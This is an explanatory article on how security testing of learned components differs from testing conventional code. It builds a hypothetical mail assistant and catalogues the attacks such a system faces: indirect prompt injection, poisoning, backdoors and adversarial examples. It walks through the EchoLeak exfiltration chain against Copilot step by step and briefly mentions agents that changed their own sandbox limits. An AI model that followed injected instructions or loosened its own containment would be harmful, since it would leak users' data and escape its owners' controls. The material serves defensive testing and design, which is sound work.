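# Security testing of learned components compared with conventional code

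## What learned components are and what software testing assumes

Security testing means running a computer system to find out whether someone could make it do things its owners forbid. Its methods developed around conventional code, which is software whose behaviour a programmer or a code-writing tool has written as explicit instructions. Many systems now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has fitted to data. Examples include spam filters, face recognisers and the large language models behind chat assistants.

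Testers of conventional code have some thirty years of practice to draw on. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) traces that practice from penetration testing (attacking a finished program from outside), through the analysis of source code and designs, to standards for how a whole organisation builds software. It places AI security in 2026 roughly where software security was in 1998, when the industry focused mainly on penetration testing and one kind of memory error, the buffer overflow. This comparison is an informed opinion. Established methods may not work on a learned component, because some of them rely on facts about code that do not hold for a trained model.

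### A mail assistant

A mail assistant opens a user's inbox, moves the spam out, summarises the rest and, on request, writes and sends replies. A company might build one from seven parts.

| Part | Kind | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mail parser | Conventional | Splits an incoming message into sender, subject, body and attachments |
| Login and permission checks | Conventional | Decide who may open which mailbox and send from which address |
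| HTML renderer | Conventional | Turns a formatted message into what the user sees on screen |
| Model-file loader | Conventional | Reads the files of weights from disk into memory |
| Tool interface | Conventional | Sends mail when the language model's output contains a request to do so |
| Spam classifier | Learned | Gives each message a probability of being spam |
| Language model | Learned | Reads the inbox and writes summaries, replies and requests to the tool interface |

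Both learned components rely on conventional code to act on their output. The spam classifier outputs a number, and conventional code compares it with a threshold to decide whether to move the message to the junk folder. The language model outputs text, and the tool interface sends mail only if it finds a request to do so in that text. The harness is the conventional code that feeds a model input, runs its tool calls and handles its output.

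### Where the behaviour comes from

A programmer writes the permission check as something like "if the person logged in does not own this mailbox, and the owner has not shared it with them, refuse." Other software translates that text into operations, which the processor carries out in order. Wolfram's *What Is Machine Learning?* describes the traditional method similarly, as explicit if-this-then-that instructions written by hand, and says that nearly all the software now running was made this way. If the check lets the wrong person in, somebody can find the condition responsible in the text.

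The method fails when nobody can write the conditions. Wolfram's example is a program that names the object in a photograph, where differences in orientation, lighting and obstructions create more cases than a person could list. Spam filtering poses a similar problem, and spammers also change their wording once a rule starts catching their messages.

So the makers of a spam classifier collect examples instead, say a million old messages that people have marked as spam or as genuine. They also choose a formula with adjustable numbers in it. In one of the simplest, a program counts how often each word $i$ occurs in the message, which gives $x_i$, and computes

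$$z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability of spam, and the $w_i$ and $b$ are the weights. Next comes a training objective, a single number that measures how wrong the formula is on the examples. A common choice is $-\log p$ for a message that people marked as spam and $-\log(1-p)$ for a genuine one, averaged over all the examples. Training is then a loop. A program takes some examples, works out which way each weight should move to lower the objective, moves every weight a small step that way, and repeats until the gains stop.

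Suppose that partway through training the weight for "prize" is 1.2, the weight for "invoice" is −0.4 and $b$ is −1.0. A message that people marked as spam contains "prize" twice and "invoice" once. Ignoring the other words, $z = -1.0 + 2.4 - 0.4 = 1.0$ and $p$ is about 0.73. The right answer was 1, so the step raises each weight in proportion to the error, 0.27, and to the word's count. With a step size of 0.1, "prize" moves to about 1.25, "invoice" to about −0.37 and $b$ to about −0.97, and the message now scores 0.76. The weight for "invoice" rose because the word appeared in a message marked as spam, not because anyone decided that the word was suspicious, and genuine messages containing it now score slightly higher too. Modern classifiers are usually neural networks, which have far more weights and many intermediate steps between input and answer, but they are trained with the same loop.

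The same training loop produces a language model when given a different objective. A conventional program first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training lowers the objective by raising the probability of the token that did come next in the training text. To produce a reply, the harness uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back in, and repeats. *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024) describes two further stages, fine-tuning, in which people supply inputs together with the outputs they want, and prompting, which steers the model without deep adjustments to the network. Developers now commonly add training that uses a score for the whole answer instead of a target text.

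A prompt is the sequence of tokens the language model receives before it starts to write. In the mail assistant, the harness builds the prompt by joining the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the mails. The model therefore receives them all as one text, whereas the permission check receives a user name and a mailbox as separate values. Whether the model treats a sentence as an instruction or as quoted mail is learned behaviour.

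In *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, Gary McGraw (2022), who wrote early books on software security and later co-founded the Berryville Institute, said that programs specify how to do a task, while machine learning specifies what the result should be. To find triangles, a programmer writes an instruction to look for three intersecting line segments, while a person training a model supplies several triangles and hopes the model learns to find others. In Decipher's *Q&A* with him, McGraw described training as working from "a big pile of what" and said that once the machine can do the task, "we still don't know how". In May 2026, the institute was still urging people to clean up their "WHAT piles".

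The triangle rule is wrong, since three lines through a single point also intersect, and anyone who reads the rule can spot the error. A model that had learned an equally wrong idea from its examples would have no written rule to read. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) describe a well-known case in which a classifier for telling huskies from wolves turned out to be detecting snow.

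"We don't know how" can mislead, because the makers of a model have the formula, the training code and all the weights. McGraw grants in the interview with Farrow that people know the theory and the code. They lack a dependable way to predict from billions of weights what the model will do with a particular message without running it. The tester may lack the "what" as well. McGraw and colleagues divide a generic learned system into nine parts, from raw data in the world to outputs. McGraw and Farrow list four that stay with the vendor when a company rents its language model: dataset assembly, the datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation. The company building the mail assistant can inspect its own spam examples but not the text its language model learned from, unless it picks one of the few models whose makers publish that text.

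### Vulnerability, testing, assurance, specification and oracle

A vulnerability is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, meaning a rule about who may do what. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public list of individual vulnerabilities, allow the policy to be "explicit or implicit", so a flaw can count even if nobody wrote down the rule it breaks. Security impact is also a criterion. If an outsider can get the mail assistant to forward a user's mail to a stranger, that violates a policy most users would take for granted, whereas a bad summary of the mail is an ordinary fault.

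*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a standard definition of security testing as exercising a system under specified conditions "to compare actual and expected behaviors". It distinguishes testing from examination, such as reading documents and configurations, and from interviewing people. All three contribute to assurance. The most useful of the several definitions of assurance in NIST's *Security Assurance* is "grounds for justified confidence" that a security claim has been or will be achieved. A clean test report is only part of such grounds, because its value as evidence depends on what the testers tried.

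A specification states what a component must and must not do, precisely enough to check the component against it. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) ask that a specification be explicit and auditable, and they do not count a bare task instruction in a prompt as one when they classify testing tools. By that standard, "help the user keep on top of their mail" is not a specification, while "never send mail to an address the user has not approved" comes much closer to being one.

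A test oracle decides whether a test run passes or fails. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, treat it formally as a partial function from test runs to true or false, where "partial" means that it may return no verdict for some runs. Mughal and Bilal give the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A tester runs it on 1900 and it returns false. To pass that result, the oracle must contain the rule that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. There is no comparable rule for judging a response to "summarise my unread mail".

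### Four assumptions behind software assurance

Software assurance relies on four assumptions: someone has written down the intended behaviour, a defect can be located in the source code, the same input gives the same result, and a repair is local. None of these is strictly true even of conventional code, but they hold often enough that whole practices depend on them.

Testing compares what a system did with what it should have done, so someone must first decide what it should have done. People turn to learned components largely because they could not write that down, and a million labelled messages give the right answer only for those messages. Plenty of conventional code also lacks a written specification, and Barr and colleagues observe that most testers in industry have no formal one and check behaviour by hand instead. But the tester of the mail parser can at least consult the published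 standards for mail formats and treat any crash as a failure.

Code review and static analysis, in which a tool inspects source code without running it, both depend on defects having a location in the source. A learned component's behaviour is spread across weights that also serve many other behaviours, so there may be no single line or weight at fault. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) cites earlier work that describes this as a transfer of control from source code to data. Defects in conventional software can also be hard to locate. Some programs arrive as closed binaries, which contain machine instructions without the source text, so the tester cannot easily read the defective code. Other flaws have no single location. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, lists design decisions and unexpected interactions between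 systems among the causes of vulnerabilities on its page *Vulnerability*. For example, the assistant's parser and renderer could each follow a sensible rule for a malformed sender address and still identify different senders.

A single test run is useful only if its result is repeatable. A programmer needs to reproduce the failure, and a pass after the repair should mean that the failure has gone. A language model's results may not be repeatable, because the harness usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The same inbox can therefore lead to a harmless summary on one run and a harmful request on the next. The random draw is a more direct cause of this variation than the slipperiness of natural language, which McGraw blames for it in Decipher. Always taking the most probable token instead removes most of the variation, though small rounding differences between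 runs can still change a close choice. The spam classifier's results are repeatable because, with fixed weights, a simple formula like the one above gives the same message the same score every time.

Race conditions can make conventional code behave differently from one run to the next, because the result depends on which of two events happens first. Suppose the assistant checks that a user may send from a shared address, then sends the mail a moment later. If an administrator withdraws the permission between those two steps, the assistant sends a forbidden mail, though the check would have stopped it had the withdrawal come a few milliseconds earlier. A tester could run that case a hundred times and never see the failure.

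The CVE Program counts vulnerabilities on the assumption that they can be repaired separately. Its rules direct the people assigning numbers to decide whether a report describes one vulnerability or two by considering whether each is "Independently Fixable". If a buffer overflow happens only when an integer overflow does (a number growing too large for its storage), the two should count as one vulnerability. Flaws in a trained model can't be separated this way, because each correction through training changes weights that other behaviours share, as the weight for "invoice" moved along with the weight for "prize". McGraw and colleagues describe an extreme case, the legal request to delete someone's data. It is hard to say what deletion would mean short of retraining the model from scratch without that data, which they call expensive and often infeasible.

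Repairs to code can also have side effects. A change to a shared library affects every program that uses it, so teams rerun old tests, called regression tests, after each change. Programmers can usually search for the places that call the library, but nobody can list every possible email on which a retrained spam classifier's answer has changed.

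## Listing the parts of a system and the kinds of flaw each can have

A security test starts with an inventory, since testers are unlikely to test a part they have not listed. The mail assistant's seven parts include only those that run when a user opens the inbox. Someone could have tampered with the spam classifier's training examples a year ago without leaving a trace in the running code. In *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023) therefore list what needs protection over a system's whole life: data sources, datasets, trained models, programs and the finished system. They also ask who supplies each item, because a supplier could tamper with it.

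For the mail assistant this adds at least five items:

- the labelled messages, and the "mark as spam" button through which users add to them
- the program that trains the spam classifier
- the supplier of the language model, and the data the supplier used
- the developer's standing instructions
- the files that come packaged with the model's weights

The packaged files are easy to miss, and they can include a template that arranges instructions and mail into a prompt. An attacker who alters this template changes how the system behaves without changing any weights. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from an American non-profit organisation, gained an entry for this attack in July 2026.

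For each item, the tester notes whether it is code or learned, who can change it, and whether text from strangers reaches it. In the mail assistant, strangers' text reaches the parser, the renderer, the classifier and the language model, because anyone can email the user.

### Flaws in code

In a memory error, a program reads or writes outside the space it has set aside for a value. If the mail parser reserves 256 bytes for a subject line and copies in a longer one, the excess overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully may be able to make the processor run it as code.

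Injection happens when code builds a command by combining its own text with outside text, and the outside text changes what the command does. The assistant's search box has this flaw if its code pastes the search term straight into a database query. The HTML renderer can have a form of injection called cross-site scripting, in which an email contains a script and the user's browser runs it.

Missing authorization means some route to the data skips the permission check. For example, the inbox page might check permissions while the web address for downloading attachments lets any logged-in user download any file.

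The fourth class, unsafe deserialization, affects the model-file loader. Deserialization means rebuilding a program's data from a saved file. Some file formats, including Pickle, a common format for saving models, can contain instructions that run during the rebuilding. An attacker could therefore use a model file to take over the machine before the model has processed any input. MITRE warns that a model may still work as expected when its file contains malicious code.

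### Flaws in learned components

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST taxonomy, separates predictive AI, such as the spam classifier, from generative AI, such as the language model. It then sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and can do. For predictive AI, it considers control of the training data, its labels, the source code, the model and the inputs the model receives in use, and the ability to query the model.

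An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a learned component give the wrong output. The small spam formula used earlier to illustrate training is easy to fool this way. After the training step, a message with "prize" twice and "invoice" once scored 0.76. If the spammer adds "invoice" four more times, the score falls to about 0.42, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 delivers the message. The code is correct, but the weights reflect a pattern in old mail that the spammer can exploit. Knowing the weights makes this easier, but someone who can only send messages and see which ones arrive could find the same change by trial and error.

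Indirect prompt injection is an attack on the language model. The attacker puts instructions into content the model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them as if the user had given them.

Poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attack on spam filters, an early target, to 2008. A spammer could open accounts with the mail service, send spam to them and mark it all as genuine. This requires control of the labels, whereas in a "clean-label" attack the attacker supplies examples but does not control how they are labeled.

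A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A poisoned spam classifier might pass any message containing one rare phrase and sort all other mail normally, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor. The attacker usually has to act twice, first to poison the training data and later to put the trigger in a message. Testers look for poisoning mainly in the training data and model files, before running the model.

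A model can also leak its training data, for instance by reproducing private text or by revealing that a particular record was in that data. Leaking an inbox that the harness has put into the prompt is a different flaw, because it depends on what the assistant can currently access. Finally, an attacker can copy a model by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. The copy has commercial value and lets the attacker prepare adversarial examples in private.

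### Flaws where code and model meet

The harness can have two further flaws. Excess tool privileges let the model do more than its task needs, such as sending mail from any address in the company when the user has only one. Trusting model output means code acts on the model's text without checking it. For example, a stranger's mail can influence what a summary contains, but a programmer may treat the summary as the company's own text and let the renderer display it without checking it.

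In the table's last column, codes starting with a dot come from Vassilev and colleagues (.022 means NISTAML.022), and those starting with T come from MITRE (T0043 means AML.T0043).

| Flaw | Where it resides | Cause | What the attacker needs | Catalogue numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory error | Code: mail parser | The program reads or writes outside a value's space | To send a mail | T0049 |
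| Injection | Code: search, HTML renderer | The program joins outside text to a command | To send a mail or type a search | T0049 |
| Missing authorization | Code: permission checks | One route to the data skips the check | Often just an ordinary account | T0049 |
| Unsafe deserialization | Code: model-file loader | Loading a file runs instructions inside it | To get a file into the place the company loads from | T0011.000 |
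| Adversarial example | Weights: spam classifier | Learned patterns differ from what people meant | To alter an input; queries or a copy help | .022, .025; T0015, T0043 |
| Indirect prompt injection | Language model | Nothing enforces a boundary between instructions and quoted text | To place text where the model will read it | .015; T0051.001 |
| Poisoning | Training data, then weights | Training fits whatever the data contain | To change some examples, sometimes also labels | .013, .024; T0020 |
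| Backdoor | Weights | Training or editing ties a behaviour to a trigger | Access to training data, code or weights, and later to an input | .023; T0018, T0043.004 |
| Leakage of training data | Weights | The model retains details of its examples | To send queries | .033, .038; T0024 |
| Model copying | Weights, through the query interface | Answers reveal enough to train an imitation | To send many queries | .031; T0024.002 |
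| Excess tool privileges | Harness: tool interface | The developer grants more than the task needs | Influence over the model's output | .039; T0053, T0086 |
| Trusting model output | Harness: tool interface, HTML renderer | Code uses the model's text unchecked | Influence over the model's output | T0077 |

The first four rows have no NIST number because Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks to other taxonomies. A tester who worked only from their list could approve the mail assistant without examining the model-file loader. MITRE covers such attacks, but its T0049 includes almost any weakness in an internet-facing program, so CWE, the public list of kinds of software weakness, is more useful for the parser. Anyone quoting the NIST numbers should check for corrections, because since June 2025 the taxonomy's publication page has listed an error on the page where the index begins.

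MITRE also labels each technique "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". Training-data poisoning and model copying are "realized", indirect prompt injection is "demonstrated", and finding out whether a record was in the training data is only "feasible". The labels can help a tester decide what to try first, but they don't measure how exposed this mail assistant is.

### Domain, emergence and opacity

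The table lists kinds of flaw, but finding actual instances of them is harder in a model than in code. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues attribute the difference to three properties of AI systems: domain, emergence and opacity (*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, 2025).

Domain refers to the jobs people give learned components, which tend to be jobs that traditional software does badly, such as recognising objects or writing text. Testers need tools suited to those jobs. When cars began to drive themselves, for example, security researchers developed virtual simulators to find out whether an attack on a vehicle's communications could cause a collision. In the mail assistant, a tester can feed the parser random bytes and watch for a crash, but testing the language model requires realistic emails and some way of judging a summary.

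Sinha and colleagues use "emergence" to mean that models succeed and fail in ways people do not predict. A few training examples may cause a failure that appears much later, in a rare situation. Common flaws in code more often come from one isolated mistake, such as a misconfigured access control, and a tester who knows the usual mistakes can look for them.

Opacity means that it is hard to find out why a failure happened when there is no written rule to read. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that closed programs and rented services are opaque to outsiders too, though their makers normally have the source code.

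Emergence probably matters most for an inventory, because a tester who cannot predict where a model will fail also cannot tell when the list of its flaws is complete. By contrast, better tools can deal with much of the domain problem, and research into how models work internally may reduce opacity.

### The missing boundary inside a language model

Prompt injection is named after injection flaws in code, such as SQL injection, in which outside text changes a database query. Programmers know how to prevent SQL injection, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against expecting the same success with prompt injection. The NCSC published the article in December 2025.

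If the assistant's search box pastes whatever the user types into a database query, an attacker can type something that ends the search term early and adds a new command. Programmers prevent this flaw, called SQL injection, by using a parameterised query, which gives the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the search term separately. The database never interprets the term as part of the command, whatever it contains. This works because a database handles instructions and data differently, and the parameterised query keeps them separate. A programmer who forgets to use one can still create the flaw, but the repair is complete wherever it is in place.

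A language model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one text, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can screen incoming email for injected instructions, train the model to prioritize real instructions, or mark which text is data. David C describes all three as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not make it.

David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose request it is carrying out. The model cannot reliably make that check, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Owners should therefore reduce both the likelihood of a successful attack and the damage it could do, and expect some risk to remain. If they cannot tolerate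 that risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

Without a built-in boundary between instructions and quoted mail, a model can't give developers the guarantee that a parameterised query gives them. It might still learn to keep them apart most of the time, much as a spam classifier sorts most mail correctly without a built-in definition of spam. David C partly allows for this by saying that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", though another passage says flatly that the risk can't be mitigated. Keeping them apart most of the time still leaves a risk, because the attacker chooses the input and can keep rewording it. Vassilev and colleagues add that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind found in cryptography, so developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work.

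However, a weakness in the model need not be a weakness in the whole system. Sinha and colleagues point out that people can build a secure system from insecure components if they add proper controls. Suppose the tool interface blocks email to any address the user has not approved, and the model cannot change the list of approved addresses. If the code is correct, a stranger's email cannot make that tool send the inbox to the stranger, even if the model follows every instruction in the email. This control does not prevent the model from leaving an important message out of a summary, because the code cannot check whether a summary is fair.

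David C recommends such safeguards and passes on a simple design rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. So the argument is sound about the model, and its author does not extend it to the whole system. The system can be adequately defended when the forbidden result is an action that ordinary code can recognise and block, and the owners can accept the loss of convenience.

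Those controls need testing as well. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a talk by Ariel Fogel, who works for a security company and contributes to OWASP, an application security community project. Fogel agreed that models still lack a reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries. In some attacks, a list of approved commands had helped the attacker because it already included every command the attack needed. In others, the output of an agent (a model that acts through tools) had changed the limits of its own sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. Security companies benefit from such warnings, but testers can check for both problems directly.

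### Where attackers get in

In 2020, much of the research on attacking learned components concerned adversarial examples, such as a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier identified as a gun. Schneier pointed out in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* that an intruder could instead break into the computer and swap the labels "gun" and "turtle". That would be far easier and would work even on a classifier that no adversarial example could fool. An intruder can also copy a model's files instead of reconstructing the model from its answers. Schneier expected most attacks on these systems to come through the conventional software around the model, as they do in cryptography, where attackers usually bypass the mathematics.

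He also advised caution about the comparison because attacking the model directly only requires using the system's normal interface, which is safer for the attacker than breaking into a network and may be easier to repeat against many targets. This matters more for the mail assistant than for an image classifier, because the attacker only has to send an email.

Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cite an analysis of 500 attacks in which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% the deployment. These figures seem to contradict Schneier, but they do not settle the question because the analysis used a collection of attacks on AI models. A thief who stole the same mail through a faulty login page would probably not appear in it.

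Testers should therefore look for flaws in both AI components and conventional software, but they have often covered only one. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of published work by red teams, groups that imitate attackers to test a system. None of the 69 papers on conventional red teams mentioned exploiting an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teams did, but none reported exploiting a flaw in conventional software.

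### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot allowed an attack that combined both kinds of weakness. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail and the company files they have permission to read. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security reported the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account.

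The attacker sent an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with confidential material. It then wrote an answer containing an image whose web address included some of the confidential text. The employee's software requested the image automatically, without the employee clicking on anything, and the request carried the text to the attacker's server.

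*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the defences that the attack got past, in enough detail to assign each step of the attack to code or to a model.

| What happened | Code or model | Kind of flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A classifier that screens for injected instructions let the mail through | Model | Adversarial example |
| Copilot put an outsider's mail into the same prompt as internal files | Code | Excess privileges |
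| The language model followed instructions in the mail | Model | Indirect prompt injection |
| A filter removed links written in one notation and missed an equivalent one | Code | Trusting model output |
| The chat window loaded the image without asking | Code | Trusting model output |
| The list of permitted sites included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses | Code | Request forgery: a server fetches an address the attacker chose |

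The second row is debatable, because retrieval systems often use a learned component to choose relevant documents. But developers decided to let the system retrieve mail from outside the company, and they could have excluded it in code.

The gap in the link filter was harmless unless someone could influence what Copilot wrote. Without a way to send data out, the language model's mistake would have produced only a strange answer. Two separate teams might each have recorded a minor fault. Microsoft scored the combined flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft officially describes the flaw as "AI command injection", as quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, but that phrase doesn't show that four of the six links in the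 attack chain were in code.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral mention two changes to the software around the language model, neither of which gives the model an internal boundary. Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and customers can reportedly keep external mail out of some of its answers.

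Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from a production AI system, although the only known thefts were demonstrations by researchers. Willison (2025) considers it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. A related flaw called ShadowLeak soon followed in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could read a user's Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that monitoring on the user's computer could miss the outgoing request because it came from the provider's servers. An inventory limited to the company's own machines would also omit this route for data to leave.

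Willison attributes such attacks to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. The mail assistant has all three by design. Copilot could not send mail by itself, so the attack on it needed an image and a Microsoft service. The mail assistant has a tool for sending mail, so an attacker might only need to get instructions to its language model.

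## Deciding what counts as a security failure when there is no specification

After listing a system's parts and the ways they can fail, a tester still has to decide which results count as failures. Barr and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour the test oracle problem. It affects both conventional code and learned components, though testers of conventional code often start with part of the answer.

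### Where code testers get their oracles

Written requirements supply some oracles. If the mail assistant must lock an account after five wrong passwords, the tester enters five wrong ones and then checks that the right one is refused.

Other oracles need no requirements for the particular program. Hardly any program is supposed to crash, so a tester can send the mail parser a million malformed messages and record a failure whenever it stops. Many memory errors do not cause a crash, however. If a subject line overruns its 256 bytes by one, the parser may overwrite something unimportant and carry on. A memory checker such as AddressSanitizer places forbidden zones around blocks of memory and stops the program as soon as it touches one. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, call this tool a "perfect crash oracle". Their team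 at Anthropic searches for flaws in widely used software with language models, and when it sent 112 findings to the makers of the Firefox browser, all of them turned out to be real. Cheap confirmation is also why memory errors are the flaws AI finds most easily, according to Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

A missing permission check doesn't make a program crash, so a testing tool can't rely on crashes to detect it. MITRE's *CWE-862*, the public entry for this weakness, includes a short program for private messages. The program checks the user's name and password, then displays whichever message number the user requests, even if the message belongs to someone else. An automated tool may be able to list every page that skips the permission check, but some pages, such as a help page, should be open to everyone, so a person has to decide which omissions are flaws.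 Carlini and colleagues report the same uncertainty for logic flaws in general, where the code does something its security model forbids without visibly malfunctioning.

Flaws that no automatic test can confirm are common. Mosk calls them "complex weaknesses" and separates them from "machine-verifiable" flaws, which a crash, a memory checker or a crafted input can confirm. In the six months before April 2026, 13 large US organisations each published an average of about 15.5 complex weaknesses and 12.9 machine-verifiable flaws a month. The mix depends on the products. Among the Chinese firms in the same study, where router makers published many of the flaws, machine-verifiable flaws were three times as common as complex weaknesses.

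Code and models therefore differ in degree. The tester of the message program can write the missing rule in one sentence: a user may read a message only if they sent or received it. A script can then check that rule for every message. The rules missing for a learned component are much harder to write.

### Why the training data cannot fill the gap

Whether a newsletter is spam depends on whether the recipient signed up for it. A complete rule for spam would have to cover consent, past dealings and whether the sender is lying, but much of that information is not in the message.

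The simpler rule "follow only the user" does not cover cases where the user asks the assistant to follow someone else's instructions. Suppose the user tells the assistant to do what Anna asks in her last email. The assistant should probably send last month's sales figures if she asks for them, but it probably should not send her the whole inbox. Both requests would come from Anna, so a rule based only on who wrote the instruction cannot distinguish them.

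The million labelled messages are not an adequate specification, even though they are the only record of what people wanted. Two classifiers can agree on all of them and disagree on the next message to arrive. The data also include people's labelling mistakes. Worse, a classifier that had accurately learned from poisoned training data would satisfy such a specification.

Training produces a rule that fits the examples, but nobody has checked that it is the rule people meant, so testers instead check narrower properties that they can write down.

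### Local robustness

Local robustness means that small changes to an input do not change a component's answer. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$, a distance $d$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, it requires that

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le \varepsilon, \quad f(x') = f(x).$$

An $x'$ that breaks this is an adversarial example. Testers can search for one or, with some models, prove that none exists.

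Whether the small spam formula is robust depends on the choice of distance. After its training step, a message with "prize" twice and "invoice" once scored 0.76, above the threshold of 0.5. If the only allowed change is adding copies of "invoice", and distance is the number added, the formula is robust around this message at $\varepsilon = 3$ but fails at $\varepsilon = 4$. If distance also counts deleted words, the formula fails at $\varepsilon = 1$, because deleting one "prize" lowers the score to 0.48.

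A small enough change to every pixel of a photograph is invisible, so it should not affect the model's answer. Text has no equally convenient measure of how small a change is. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a spammer can rewrite a whole message and still make the same offer. A tester who tests only changes of up to three words will miss the rewritten message.

Robustness also cannot hold around every message. If someone turns a spam message into a genuine one a word at a time, the classifier's answer has to change at some step, and the classifier is not robust around the messages just before and after that step. Testers therefore check robustness only around messages they choose. Even there, robustness only requires the classifier to give similar messages the same answer, so a classifier that calls everything genuine is perfectly robust.

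### Metamorphic relations

A tester who does not know the square of 317 can still check that a program gives the same answer for 317 and −317. This is metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) uses squaring to explain it and lists Meta, NASA and Google among its users. The tester writes down a relation between two inputs and the relation that should then hold between the results:

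$$R_{\text{in}}(x, x') \;\Rightarrow\; R_{\text{out}}(f(x), f(x')).$$

Local robustness has the same form as a metamorphic relation, with "$x'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$" as the input relation. But a metamorphic relation can also involve a large change to the input, as long as the tester knows how that change should affect the result.

For the mail assistant, let $A(x)$ be the set of addresses it sends mail to when given the inbox $x$ and a fixed request from the user. The tester makes $x'$ by adding to a stranger's message one sentence that asks the assistant to forward the thread to an outside address, then checks that $A(x') = A(x)$. This tests for indirect prompt injection without the tester having to specify the correct addresses, so it can be applied to thousands of inboxes. Because the language model's output varies between runs, the tester should run each version several times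 before attributing a difference to the added sentence.

A metamorphic test passes if the assistant makes the same mistake before and after the input is changed, such as emailing a stranger both times. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) also notes that labelled answers reveal more faults, though people have to produce the labels.

The opposite error happens when the relation is wrong for some inputs. For example, replacing a word with a synonym usually preserves the meaning of a sentence, but not always. A large share of the 937 apparent violations reviewed manually in the same study were false alarms, mostly because of this kind of limitation in the method rather than anything peculiar to language models. The forwarding test is less prone to this error than a synonym test because the tester knows that the added sentence came from a stranger.

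### Differential testing

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two systems that should agree and investigates any case where their outputs differ. For example, the assistant's parser and renderer should extract the same sender from a malformed address. Anthropic uses this idea when testing how well language models can attack V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. For the less severe attacks, it runs each attempt on a vulnerable version and a repaired one, then compares the results. The comparison needs no human or model judge, and because the repair is the relevant difference between the versions, a different result is good evidence that the attack used the flaw.

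Two language models differ by far more than a single fix. If both summarise the same inbox, their wording will almost never match, so comparing the text would flag nearly every run. Comparing the addresses each model tries to send mail to is more useful, though a disagreement does not show which model is wrong.

Comparing two systems finds nothing when both make the same mistake, and learned components often do. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared human labels with the verdicts of four models that classify text as harmful or harmless. On several kinds of request, the models agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. On cases where all the other models had failed, the accuracy of three of the models fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. It would have stayed about the same if the models had made their mistakes independently.

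### Predicates over a run

A run of the mail assistant leaves a record, $\tau$, of the user's request, the mails the assistant read, the tools it used and its reply. A predicate is a yes-or-no test on that record. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines two predicates for indirect prompt injection. $\Phi_{\text{adv}}(\tau)$ is 1 if the assistant carried out the attacker's task, and $\Phi_{\text{user}}(\tau)$ is 1 if it finished the user's task.

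Suppose the user asks the assistant to accept Anna's invitation for Tuesday, and an email from a stranger contains a hidden instruction to forward the latest invoice. The assistant could carry out both instructions, only the user's, only the stranger's, or neither.

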